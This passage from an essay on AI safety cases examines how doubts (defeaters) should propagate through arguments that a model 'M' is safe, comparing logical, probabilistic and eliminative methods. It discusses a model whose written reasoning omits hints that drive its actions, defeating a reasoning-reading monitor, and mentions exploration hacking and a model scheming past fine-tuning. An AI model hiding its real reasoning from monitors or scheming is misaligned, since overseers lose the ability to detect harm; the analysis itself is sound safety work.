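Refuting a defeater reinstates its target, as on Pollock's account, along with the claims above that target. Answering only part of the doubt is not enough, as Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate with an electrician who has installed a light. The case for the light rests on the bulb, the switch and the wiring all working. A reviewer objects that any of the three might work now but fail soon. Evidence that the bulb is a long-life LED refutes the objection for the bulb. Nobody has examined whether the switch or the wiring will last, so the objection as a whole is unsupported rather than refuted, and the top claim is unsupported too.

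If the defeater turns out to be right, the authors can repair the argument or the system, for instance by adding a monitor that detects the hazard in operation. They can then mark the defeater as addressed and keep it as a comment for later readers. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way of documenting defeaters, recommends recording the reasons for dismissing a doubt and the assumptions behind them, so that a reviewer can reopen it if the context changes. If M's company dismissed the finding about hints because M mostly works on long tasks, a reviewer should reopen it when staff start giving M short ones.

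Engineers can also accept a doubt as a residual risk. *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a third fault arriving when the argument covers only two. The engineers can estimate how likely that is and how bad it would be, and may decide that the risk is acceptable or unavoidable. They must decide this consciously and record the decision in the case.

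Under the rules, an accepted defeater counts as false, just as if somebody had refuted it. If M's company accepted the doubt about A2, G2, G3 and G0 would all become true again without any new tests. The company would first have to justify the risk as tolerable, which would be difficult when two of the three branches rest on A2 and nobody knows how often M's reasoning omits something important. But the rules provide no way to distinguish a good justification from a bad one, so the method's strictness depends on the people who approve residual risks.

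Accepted doubts may also accumulate. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) consider the number of these doubts as well as their likelihood and severity, since hundreds of minor warnings from a code-checking program are more concerning than tens.

### The rules applied to M

Before the experiment with planted hints, the company has justified A1, A2 and A3 as assumptions, and its tests have gone well. All the claims are true. Then the researchers find that M's written reasoning rarely mentions hints that change what M does. The consequences follow in order:

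1. The defeater is true, so A2 becomes unsupported.
2. G2 needs A2, so G2 becomes unsupported.
3. G3 needs both A2 and A3. A3 is still true, but G3 becomes unsupported anyway.
4. G1 needs A1, A3 and the capability test. The finding affects none of them, so G1 remains true.
5. G0 needs G1, G2 and G3, so G0 becomes unsupported.

The company could instead write the finding as the exact defeater "M's written reasoning does not reflect what drives its actions". A2 would then be false, but nothing above it would change, because a false premise and an unsupported one have the same effect on an ordinary step.

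The result would also have been the same months earlier if a researcher had recorded a doubt about M's reasoning and nobody had investigated it, because an open question and a confirmed failure have the same effect on G0. A reader has to look at the defeater to tell whether it is unsupported and somebody needs to investigate it, or it is true and somebody needs to change the case.

The withdrawal may affect more than M's own case. If the company cites G0 in another safety case, such as one for letting M write code for its successor, G0's new status applies there and that case loses its top claim too.

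### Programs that keep track of their assumptions

AI researchers worked on a similar problem in the 1970s. A program that reasons from incomplete information has to make assumptions, and when one turns out to be wrong, it has to work out which other beliefs to give up. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that records the justification for each belief. The program can then trace any belief back to its assumptions and, when it retracts an assumption, update the beliefs that depend on it. Doyle published a longer account, *A Truth Maintenance System*, in 1979.

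In Doyle's system a belief is "in" if it has a valid justification and "out" if it has none. "Out" is therefore close to "unsupported", and de Kleer (1986) points out in *An Assumption-based TMS* that not believing a statement is different from believing that it is false. When a justification fails, Doyle's system doesn't withdraw the belief at once, as the rule of withdrawing every claim above an open doubt would. According to a lecture slide titled *Truth-Maintenance Procedure*, the program first looks for another valid justification and marks the belief "out" only if it finds none. It then passes any change on to the beliefs that depend on it.

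De Kleer's own system does more computation in advance. With each conclusion, it stores every minimal set of assumptions that is enough to establish it, leaving out any set already found to be contradictory. A set is minimal if it contains no other stored set. To find out whether a conclusion survives the loss of an assumption, the program checks whether the remaining assumptions still include every member of at least one stored set. De Kleer wanted a program to retract only the conclusions that a contradiction affects, which had required a lot of computation in earlier systems.

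Suppose M's company adds a second monitor, which reads only M's actions and ignores its reasoning. The new argument for G2 rests on a new assumption, A4, that harmful actions are recognisable without the reasoning behind them. If the company treats each monitor as sufficient by itself, and takes the test evidence as given, de Kleer's method produces these sets:

| Claim | Sufficient assumptions before | Sufficient assumptions with A4 | If A2 then fails |
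|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | {A1, A3} | {A1, A3} | Survives |
| G2 | {A2} | {A2} or {A4} | Survives |
| G3 | {A2, A3} | {A2, A3} | Loses support |
| G0 | {A1, A2, A3} | {A1, A2, A3} | Loses support |

The second monitor saves G2 but not G0, because G0 also needs G3 and the only argument for G3 uses A2. An argument for G0 that used the new monitor would need A1, A2, A3 and A4, and the system discards that set because it contains a smaller set already stored. To protect G0, the top claim, the company would also need an argument for G3 that doesn't use A2, perhaps an audit based entirely on what M does.

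### Why subclaims are joined by "and"

Assurance 2.0 would normally withdraw G2 in this example despite the second monitor. It almost always joins the subclaims of a step with "and", so all of them must be true. If G2 rested on both monitors, the failure of either assumption would leave it unsupported, so adding the second monitor would make G2 more likely to be withdrawn.

Bloomfield and colleagues defend the practice with the example of a system that has two redundant parts, A and B, and is safe if either works. The correct argument joins three claims with "and", showing that the system is safe in every situation: with both parts working, with A alone and with B alone. Arguing that A works or B works seems natural, but a developer could then complete the argument by considering only the situation in which A works, although nobody knows in advance which part will fail. The developer also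 needs to consider the situation in which both parts work, since they might interfere with each other.

They also reject "or" for alternative arguments. An author might offer two arguments for the same claim in case the assessors dislike one of them. If "or" joined the two, the author could finish the first and leave the second blank, which would defeat the purpose of having both.

Their main exception is a reusable template, in which only one branch applies to any particular system. The template for the light, for example, accepts either an LED or a bulb labeled as lasting 10,000 hours. "Or" is also appropriate in an argument that a system is unsafe, since a single failure can be enough.

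The 2025 report by Bloomfield and Rushby describes a case much closer to M's two monitors. Engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing has not covered quite enough of the program, so they add static analysis, which examines code without running it. Each method eliminates some of the concerns about the claim, and Bloomfield and Rushby allow the conclusion only when both arguments are sound. Some safety engineers would instead treat the methods as alternatives. In Bloomfield and Rushby's numerical treatment, however, the second method can raise confidence in the claim.

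This is a fair answer when the second argument was added because the first was too weak. If the company added the action-only monitor to cover harm that the first monitor missed, nobody has shown that the action-only monitor is enough by itself, and G2 should lose its support when A2 fails. If the company has shown that the second monitor is sufficient, it can delete the branch that uses A2, explain why the rest is enough and restore G2. The truth maintenance system reaches the same result immediately, but only because somebody recorded each monitor as sufficient, which the system cannot check. Under Assurance 2.0, the company has to defend that judgement after the failure, when it knows more about what went wrong.

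### Reasoning while objections remain open

Defeasible logics, such as Pollock's, allow a reasoner to draw conclusions even while some of the information conflicts. Bloomfield and colleagues decline to use these methods because they want to identify which parts of the case are in dispute, so that its authors can settle them, rather than determine what a reader may reasonably conclude in the meantime.

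Phan Minh Dung's theory of argumentation shows how much this choice matters. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. The framework leaves out the arguments' content. A set of arguments is admissible if none of its members attacks another and the set counterattacks every argument that attacks a member. Dung shows that many of the main defeasible logics, including Pollock's, are special forms of this theory.

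A framework may have several admissible sets, and Dung offers a bold and a cautious way to choose among them. A bold reasoner adopts a "preferred extension", an admissible set as large as possible, while a cautious one adopts the "grounded extension". If the set of arguments is finite, the reasoner can build the grounded extension by starting with the arguments that no argument attacks, adding any that those arguments defend, and repeating until there is nothing more to add.

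Take three arguments about M:

- S: the company would detect harmful actions, because its monitor reads M's reasoning.
- D: M's reasoning omits hints that change what M does.
- R: the experiment used only one kind of hint, so it may not apply to M's ordinary work.

D attacks S, and R attacks D. No argument attacks R, so R enters the grounded extension first. R defends S against D, so S enters next. Even the cautious reasoner now accepts that the company would detect harmful actions.

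Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, R cannot restore G2 even if R is correct. R is an ordinary defeater of D, so it only makes D unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks its target. To restore G2, the company has to show that D is false, with contrary evidence or an exact defeater. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to rely on the system. That seems right for a safety case, because a company can nearly always think of another reason why an unfavorable experiment might not apply. A user of Dung's theory could refuse to count R as an attack on D, but the theory does not specify how good an objection must be to count.

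The approaches give more similar results when two arguments attack each other. In a standard example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he was not. Each conclusion has its own preferred extension, but the grounded extension is empty. A cautious reasoner accepts neither argument, much as Assurance 2.0 leaves a contested claim unsupported.

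### Cases that are never free of doubt

The rules suit a safety case that is nearly complete, and a frontier AI case may never reach that point. In the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues, two of the side claims have no evidence. Unless the authors can justify them as assumptions, both side claims and the top claim are unsupported before any critic raises a doubt. The debate sketch depends on a guarantee against exploration hacking that nobody knows how to provide. After approval, any new result about elicitation or monitoring is a possible defeater for several cases at once.

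If G0 is unsupported all year, its status is the same in a week with one trivial query as in a week when the monitor stopped working. Employees may ignore the status. They may also stop recording doubts, or get used to accepting them as residual risks, and the case would then look healthy under the rules.

Rushby responds to part of this by arguing that a well-prepared case already answers the credible objections, so reviewers can quickly dismiss a doubt that repeats an old one, and that this gets easier as the case matures. That is plausible for aircraft software, where many objections are familiar, but less so for AI models, because an answer recorded for one model may not hold for a more capable successor.

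A more useful reply is that some shortcomings do not call for strict treatment. All testing is incomplete, and Rushby classes this as "graduated" defeat, which engineers manage by testing more or adding another kind of evidence. "Noetic" defeat means that the whole basis of the evidence is flawed, for example because engineers tested a different version of the software from the one in use. Authors must eliminate noetic defeaters but need only manage graduated ones. If M's reasoning had omitted 2 per cent of the planted hints, the company might have treated the omissions as a limit on the monitor's accuracy. Since the reasoning rarely mentions the hints, the finding casts doubt on the basis of the monitor's test. Many results will fall between these two cases, and somebody will have to decide how to classify them.

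Barrett and colleagues, who tried the method on part of the cyber template, accept that new threats and vulnerabilities will appear after deployment. They want developers to be able to find and investigate possible defeaters quickly, starting with the most significant. That requires ranking the defeaters, which cannot be done with the three values alone. But logical status is only one part of the assessment in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), which also covers probability, the examination of objections and the residual risks.

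The rules can also withdraw a claim for a poor reason. The debate sketch includes an assumption whose failure would only make the system less useful, yet if that assumption were defeated, the rules would withdraw the safety claim that rests on it. This is a flaw in how the argument was drawn, since a safety claim should not rest on a premise it does not need, but the people who find the defeater will be working with the diagram they have.

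Under the propagation rules, the company can no longer cite the safety case as its reason for using M while G0 is unsupported. The rules don't determine whether staff may keep using M, so the company could stop all use, restrict M to a few tasks, or carry on while engineers investigate.

### Doubt that runs downward

Under the rules, doubt spreads only upward, which Bloomfield and colleagues concede is open to dispute. A step near the top of a case often replaces a vague claim with a precise one. If a reviewer challenges that step, the rest of the case may prove the wrong thing. In the light example, "the light is OK" should have meant that the light works now and will go on working for some time, but the precise claim was only that it works now. The claims about the bulb, the switch and the wiring remain true under the rules, although each needs more work.

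Shared assumptions raise a harder problem. If the premises of a deductive step guarantee its conclusion, a false conclusion means that at least one premise is false, although a false premise does not make the conclusion false. Suppose a harmful action by M gets past the monitor and shows that G2 is false. Something in the argument for G2 must then be wrong, and A2 is an obvious candidate. The rules still leave A2 true, so G3, which also rests on A2, keeps its support even though the incident is a good reason to re-examine G3.

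Truth maintenance systems can help with this kind of search. de Kleer describes a program for finding faults in electronic circuits, which assumes that each component works and predicts the measurements an engineer should get. When the predictions conflict, at least one of the assumptions behind them is false, so the program can narrow the fault to a set of components and suggest what to measure next. The same reasoning would give M's company a list of assumptions that might be false, including A2. It would not show which one was false, because the monitor might have missed the action for some other reason, such as a test that did not resemble M's ordinary work.

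Bloomfield and colleagues reply that no calculation can determine which parts of a contested argument its authors should change, so there can be "no uncontested rule for propagation of doubt". Their rules are meant only to determine whether the argument is valid and, if it is not, to direct attention to the parts most likely to need it. They consider upward propagation effective for this and easy to understand.

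The reply is reasonable, but it limits what a reader can infer from a claim that survives. When A2 fails, G1 still counts as true because no recorded doubt lies beneath it. Nobody has checked whether the capability test relied on M's reasoning in a way the table leaves out.

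## Lowering confidence by degrees

Under the strict rule, G0 has the same status whether M's reasoning has proved unreliable or someone has only wondered whether it might be. Other safety engineers prefer to measure how strongly people should believe a claim, and to lower that belief in proportion to the strength of each defeater. Confidence is the probability an assessor assigns to a claim being true, and doubt is one minus confidence.

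The main argument for this view is that decisions about risk also come in degrees. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that a proper assessment of risk requires a figure for confidence in the safety claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for using one:

R = p × R₁ + (1 − p) × R₂,

where p is the confidence in the safety case, R₁ is the risk if the case is right and R₂ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose M's company expects 0.1 harmful incidents a year if its case is right and 2 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.91 it should expect about 0.27 incidents a year, and at 0.47 about 1.1. A manager can weigh those figures against the value of M's work, which is hard to do with the word "unsupported".

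Bloomfield and Rushby also give historical examples of the risks of expressing confidence in words and in numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, and a number would have exposed the disagreement. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers were seriously worried about the rocket's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left those worries out.

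### Two simple formulas

An assessor first assigns a confidence to each of the lowest claims, then works upward. When a parent claim needs all of its subclaims, there are two simple ways to combine them:

- Sum of doubts: doubt in the parent = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ, up to a maximum of 1.
- Product of confidences: confidence in the parent = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

The sum gives a lower bound on confidence however the claims are related, because the chance that at least one of them is false cannot exceed the total of their separate chances of being false. The bound is exact only if no two of the claims can be false together. Independent doubts can coincide, and the sum then counts the overlap twice, although Barrett and colleagues describe it as exact for independent doubts. The product is exact when the claims are independent.

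The table applies both formulas to M's case, with invented figures for the three branches.

| | G1 | G2 | G3 | G0 by sum of doubts | G0 by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A2 fails | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| After A2 fails | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

The formulas give nearly the same result when the doubts are small, but their results diverge as the doubts grow. Both results measure only confidence that G1, G2 and G3 are all true, so neither means that M is probably dangerous.

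The arithmetic calculates how a loss of confidence in G2 affects G0, but someone first has to decide that the finding about planted hints should cut G2 from 0.97 to 0.60, rather than to 0.85 or 0.30. The experiment covered one kind of hint, and no formula converts that fact into a confidence value.

Both formulas also tend to give more thorough arguments lower figures. Every additional claim adds doubt, so a team that replaces one vague step with five careful ones usually gets a lower result. For 100 independent claims at 0.99 each, multiplying the confidences gives 0.37, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives zero. Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both formulas but no longer do so for general use, because the results are nearly always very low and hardly depend on how the argument is built.

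They now choose the rule based on why a step has several subclaims. Their example has three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relationship unknown | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| All needed, each building on the one before | Multiply confidences that take the earlier claims as given | 0.76 |
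| Each covers a separate share of the possible problems | Average, weighted by share | 0.87 |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| Each addresses the whole claim, independently | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

In the third row, confidence in the later claims is assumed to rise to 0.89 and 0.95 once the earlier ones are known to be true. The fourth row uses weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

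With M's reduced figures, the first of these rules gives a confidence in G0 of 0.38 and the last gives 0.998, so the choice of rule can matter more than the defeater. Only the first three rows could apply to M, because its argument needs all three branches, but a company that wanted a higher figure could redescribe its branches as independent layers of protection.

### When safeguards share an assumption

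Multiplying the doubts about several safeguards can understate the remaining doubt if the safeguards share an assumption. Suppose a company has three safeguards, any one of which is enough to prevent the harm, and each fails 3 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is 0.03³, or 0.000027. If all three depend on one assumption and fail only when it is false, the chance is 0.03, about 1,100 times higher.

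Most real cases lie between these extremes, but even a small shared weakness makes losing all three safeguards much more likely. Suppose the common assumption fails only 0.3 per cent of the time, which accounts for a tenth of each safeguard's failures, and the rest are independent. The chance of losing all three is then about 0.3 per cent, still more than 100 times what it would be if all the failures were independent.

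Engineers faced this problem in software long before AI. To make a critical program more reliable, they can have separate teams write several versions, hoping the versions won't fail on the same inputs. In *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, Littlewood (2000) calls claims that such versions are independent "not believable" and holds that dependence between versions is the main limit on the reliability anyone can claim.

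The same reasoning applies to arguments. A "multi-legged" argument supports one claim in two or more ways, for example by testing a program and by proving mathematically that it meets its specification. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, by Bloomfield and Littlewood, compares this to not putting all your eggs in one basket. Their earlier paper, *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003), considers how such diversity affects confidence. If the tests and the proof both rely on the same mistaken specification, each leg can look sound while the program does the wrong thing.

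Bloomfield and Rushby address this risk with a side claim that the legs are sufficiently different. In their example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90 per cent. Multiplying the doubts of 5 and 10 per cent leaves 0.5 per cent doubt, or 99.5 per cent confidence. They then multiply this confidence by their confidence in the side claim. If that is 90 per cent, the result is 89.5 per cent.

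That is lower than the 95 per cent from testing alone, which is odd because the static analysis found nothing wrong. The multiplication treats a failure of independence as if it left the claim with no support. If the two legs overlapped completely, the paper's own rule of taking the highest figure would still give 95 per cent.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network makes these dependencies explicit. The analyst draws a node for each uncertain statement and an arrow between two nodes wherever the truth of one statement affects the probability of the other, then fills in a table of probabilities for each node. When new information arrives, the analyst fixes the value of one node and software uses Bayes' theorem to update the rest.

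In a small network for M, A2 has arrows to G2 and G3. Suppose the experiment leaves the company thinking that A2 is as likely to hold as not, and that the company makes these estimates:

| | If A2 holds | If A2 fails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in G2 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Confidence in G3 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The overall figures are the ones used earlier, but G0 comes out differently. If G2 and G3 are otherwise independent, and G1 is independent of both, confidence in G0 is

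0.98 × (0.5 × 0.97 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.23 × 0.64) ≈ 0.53.

The simple product was 0.47 because it counted the doubt about A2 twice, once in each branch. Accounting for the shared assumption raises confidence in the argument here, since G2 and G3 tend to be true together.

G2 and G3 also tend to be false together, which is the greater danger. If harm requires both a badly disposed model and a monitor that misses its actions, then it requires both claims to be false. The probability of that is 0.40 × 0.20, or 0.08, if the claims are treated as independent, but 0.14 in the network. Because the shared assumption also raises confidence in G0, an assessor who looked only at that confidence would miss the added risk.

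A network can also pass doubt downward, whereas the rules of Assurance 2.0 do not. If a harmful action gets past the monitor, the analyst marks G2 as false. The chance that A2 holds then falls from 0.50 to about 0.04, and confidence in G3 falls from 0.80 to 0.65, so the incident counts against the alignment audit even though no one has examined the audit.

Littlewood and Wright's *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* uses a network of this kind to study how two legs, testing and formal verification, increase confidence in a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby adapt it to ask how far a test result should change belief in a program. Their network includes the specification, the program and the "oracle", which decides whether each test output is right. With their invented figures, confidence that the program is correct rises only from about 98.5 to 99.5 per cent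 if it passes its tests. If the program fails, confidence drops to 59 per cent, but no lower, because a bad oracle could have caused the failure.

They then add a check that the specification is clear enough to test against. Among programs that pass this check, a failed test lowers confidence to 36 per cent. A defeater therefore lowers confidence more when people trust the test that produced it, just as an engineer would give more weight to a surprising result from a trusted instrument.

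Building such a network takes effort and judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody can derive one automatically from a safety case, because the written argument omits the dependencies the network is meant to represent. They recommend networks for the steps with complicated dependencies and simpler rules elsewhere. If the assumption that failed was never a node in the network, the analyst also has to redraw the network, already knowing the result.

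### Telling ignorance from disbelief

A confidence of 0.60 in G2 might mean that there is good evidence on both sides, or that there is little evidence at all. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting an assessor divide a total "mass" of 1 among sets of possibilities and leave some of it uncommitted. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a poor sensor pointed at a traffic light. An assessor might assign some mass to red, some to green, and some to "red or yellow" if the sensor cannot tell those two colors apart.

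Each claim then has two values, belief and plausibility. Belief is the mass that supports the claim, and plausibility is one minus the belief that the claim is false. The theory can represent the difference between Pollock's two kinds of defeater, as these invented figures for G2 show.

| | Mass for G2 | Mass against | Uncommitted | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
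| After an undercutting defeater | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| After a rebutting defeater | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The finding about hints belongs in the second row because nobody has seen the monitor miss anything. A harmful action that got past the monitor would belong in the third row. The two cases need different responses, but a single probability would be 0.60 for both.

Dempster's original rule for combining independent sources can leave too little uncertainty when the sources conflict. It multiplies their masses, discards the combinations that contradict each other and scales up the rest. Suppose one test puts 0.9 of its mass on "the monitor works", another puts 0.9 on "the monitor does not work", and each leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The rule discards 81 per cent of the combined mass as contradictory, then assigns 0.47 to each answer and only 0.05 to "don't know", although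 such sharp disagreement is a strong reason to suspect that one of the tests is faulty.

Researchers have proposed many other rules, and safety case methods differ in which ones they use. Bloomfield and Rushby reject the whole approach for Assurance 2.0. They think it represents logical reasoning poorly and addresses three questions at once: whether the argument is logically sound, whether it survives objections, and how strong it is.

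### Counting the doubts removed

Eliminative argumentation measures confidence by counting the doubts that have been eliminated, without using probabilities. The premise is that people gain confidence in a claim by identifying reasons to doubt it and showing that those reasons do not apply. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute propose this as a basis for confidence in an assurance case. They write the confidence as i|n, where n is the number of doubts identified and i is the number eliminated.

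The doubts can concern a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) calls a doubt about the evidence an "undermining" defeater, a third kind alongside Pollock's two. If the company had recorded the monitor test incorrectly, that would undermine E2.

Suppose M's company lists ten doubts about G2 and eliminates them all, giving a count of 10|10. If the planted hints then raise an unlisted doubt, the count becomes 10|11. If the list already included a doubt about the reliability of M's reasoning, and the team had wrongly eliminated it, the count becomes 9|10. The change is small in both cases, even though the doubt concerns the monitor's main source of information.

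The count is therefore a poor guide to how much a defeater matters, and reading it as a fraction would be a mistake. A team that thinks of three doubts and answers them all has 3|3, but a team that thinks of forty and answers thirty-eight, giving 38|40, has probably learned more about its system. The method does identify each open doubt, whereas a probability of 0.60 doesn't show what went wrong.

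BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, has used both approaches. Between 2010 and 2016 it prepared assurance cases using both GSN and Bayesian networks, and its auditors accepted them. For its 2018 certification it turned to eliminative induction. In its account, the company concedes that this method is not quantitative, but values being able to doubt the structure of the argument as well as the evidence.

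Supporters of these methods still disagree about what happens to confidence when somebody answers a doubt. Some think it only returns to its earlier level, while others think it should end up higher because the claim has survived a test. Barrett and colleagues leave the question open, although some of their calculations assume the second view.

### A trial on the cyber template

Barrett and colleagues tried the two simple formulas on the part of the cyber template that deals with novel attacks. They invented a version with deadlines, in which the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. The claim for each stage has one figure for its evidence and another for a side claim. A seventh figure covers the assumption that no time is lost between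 stages.

For illustration they chose values between 0.6 and 0.9. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum gives zero confidence, and the product gives 0.17. They then worked backwards from a target of 95 per cent. If all seven components are equally certain, each must reach about 99.3 per cent:

- By the sum of doubts, 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929.
- By the product, 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927.

The seven components are a small part of one template. With 70 components, each would need about 99.93 per cent confidence. Barrett and colleagues expect even the lower figure for seven components to be extremely difficult to reach, particularly for claims about the future, such as the claim that the developer will shut the system down within a day.

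Bloomfield and Rushby later re-examined this example with their newer rules and concluded that the product is exactly right for it, because each stage presupposes the one before. The newer rules therefore do not make the argument stronger. If each stage has a fair chance of failing, a plan that needs every stage to succeed will probably fail.

One way to get the inputs is the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no panel of experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now far behind the best. They assigned the copies 40 professional roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave estimates for up to five rounds, stopping early if the spread fell below ten percentage points. Barrett and colleagues weighted the final figure toward the copies whose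 answers varied least.

The researchers tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the human forecasters' and, on these questions, better calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. The panel also tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

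The researchers call this preliminary support, which seems right. Metaculus questions have answers that anyone can check within months. Whether a company would resist shutting down a profitable model is a different sort of question, so the panel's record on Metaculus questions is weak evidence of how well it would judge this one.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Seven of the estimates fell between 62 and 73 per cent. The eighth, that a model would scheme and get past fine-tuning, was 19 per cent. If the eight were independent, the chance that none of them holds would be about 0.03 per cent. That figure applies to the template as written, not to a finished argument, because Barrett and colleagues expect developers to fix or reduce most of these problems before relying on such a case.

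### Which defeater to investigate first

Numbers may be more useful for deciding where to look than for deciding whether a system is safe. Barrett and colleagues propose an order of work for a team with more doubts than time. The team starts with defeaters that challenge a step of reasoning, then takes those that would force the widest changes to the argument or the system. It ranks the rest by a score:

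(weight × probability that the defeater holds + weight × impact) ÷ (weight × effort to resolve it).

A defeater's impact is how much confidence in the top claim rises if the team refutes the defeater. The trial compares two defeaters. D1 is evidence that past attacks went unnoticed for weeks, and D2 is evidence that managers under pressure ignore shutdown protocols. All the weights are 1.

| | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
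|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, late detection | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| D2, ignored protocol | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The team should therefore investigate D1 first. But impact hardly affects these scores, because its values are so much smaller than the probabilities. A defeater that was certain to hold, had no impact and took the same effort as D1 would score 1.67 and rank first. Barrett and colleagues advise teams to check how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. Multiplying probability by impact would be a simpler fix, since a defeater with no impact would then score zero.

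The researchers define impact as the confidence gained by dismissing a doubt, which is also the wrong measure once people rely on the case. M's company needs to know how much confidence it would lose if the doubt proved correct, and which permissions depend on that confidence. The scheme also assumes that defeaters are independent, and the researchers list ways they may not be. One test might settle two doubts, or fixing one problem might make another irrelevant.

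They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the figures are best for comparisons and "what if" questions. They also suggest putting a probability in the claim, for example that the chance of cyber losses above some sum is no more than some percentage. A developer might be able to support such a claim with more confidence than a flat statement that the risk is acceptable.

### Counterexamples and replies

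*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), by Graydon and Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center, is the most thorough criticism of numerical confidence. They examined twelve published methods, reproducing the original examples where they could and then changing them to see whether the results remained believable. They found counterexamples for nine of the methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could replicate, and one had an example that was unsuitable for this test.

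Methods for scoring confidence most often fail by letting good evidence hide bad evidence. One method, based on Dempster-Shafer theory, gave a score of 0.80 to the claim that engineers had dealt with all 21 hazards of a system. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence for one hazard almost worthless, the score fell only to 0.77. The method still rated the argument acceptable, although an engineer who saw that evidence would stop and investigate.

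Merging 19 of the well-supported hazards into one then lowered the score to 0.08, although neither the system nor what anybody knew about it had changed. How finely to divide a list of hazards is largely a matter of taste, yet the score depends on that choice as much as on the system.

A Bayesian method failed in another way. It gave about 89 per cent confidence that a system was safe when confidence in the completeness of the hazard list was 85 per cent, and still gave 86 per cent when confidence in the list's completeness was cut to 0.1 per cent. Another method used a questionnaire to rate the people who compiled a hazard log. It could give top marks to two engineers with a long record of incompetence, because the rating depended on whether information about their competence existed, not on its content.

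Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these examples don't affect their own method because they check the logic first. Nobody would accept a claim as true on almost worthless evidence, so the argument would fail before anyone calculated a number. They also multiply by confidence in the side claim, so a drop in confidence that the hazard list is complete lowers the result proportionally. They regard the example about dividing hazards as contrived, because a real argument has natural divisions and splitting one body of evidence into ten parts leaves each part weaker.

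The first reply is sound for a finished case, but it does not help a company that wants to use numbers to keep relying on G0 after A2 has failed. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only when no active defeaters remain, so under their method G0 would have no figure until the company repaired the argument or accepted the doubt as a residual risk. The logical check is meant to prevent confidence figures such as 0.38, 0.47 or 0.53 for a damaged case. Someone who uses them anyway faces the original objection, because strong evidence for G1 could make a broken G2 look tolerable.

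Graydon and Holloway also object that the evidence for these methods is thin. Most proposals offer a single example with a plausible answer. Of the two empirical studies they found, one used 31 master's students both to set the method's parameters and to assess its accuracy. The other asked 21 safety experts whether a method would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral, but their opinions don't measure accuracy.

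Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for a trustworthy method. First, it should give similar results when different people apply it to the same argument. Second, it should give similar results when different engineers write acceptable arguments for the same system. Third, high confidence should go with fewer accidents. The Delphi panel does well on part of the first test, since repeated runs differed by only a few percentage points. But Graydon and Holloway note that a method which always reported "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable. The third test is the important one, but it is hard to carry out because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential.

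Practitioners share the scepticism. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people about how they gain confidence in assurance cases. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of them viewed numerical methods negatively and only one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that simpler calculations, used alongside the logical checks, will persuade some sceptics.

Even with a trustworthy number, people would need a rule for acting on it. Graydon and Holloway observe that few of the proposals specify one, so a reader cannot tell whether 80 per cent confidence is ample or far too little for putting a system into service. M's company has the same problem when confidence in G0 drops from 0.91 to 0.47, unless it decided beforehand the lowest figure it would accept.

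## Tracing the damage and leaving the verdict to engineers

Before a company can withdraw a claim or lower its confidence in it, someone has to find out which parts of the case the failure affects. Engineers who maintain safety cases for working systems treat this as a large part of their job. They follow the links in the diagram to list everything the failure might affect, judge each item separately and repair the ones that need it. A claim stands until an engineer decides otherwise, whereas automatic withdrawal removes its support at once.

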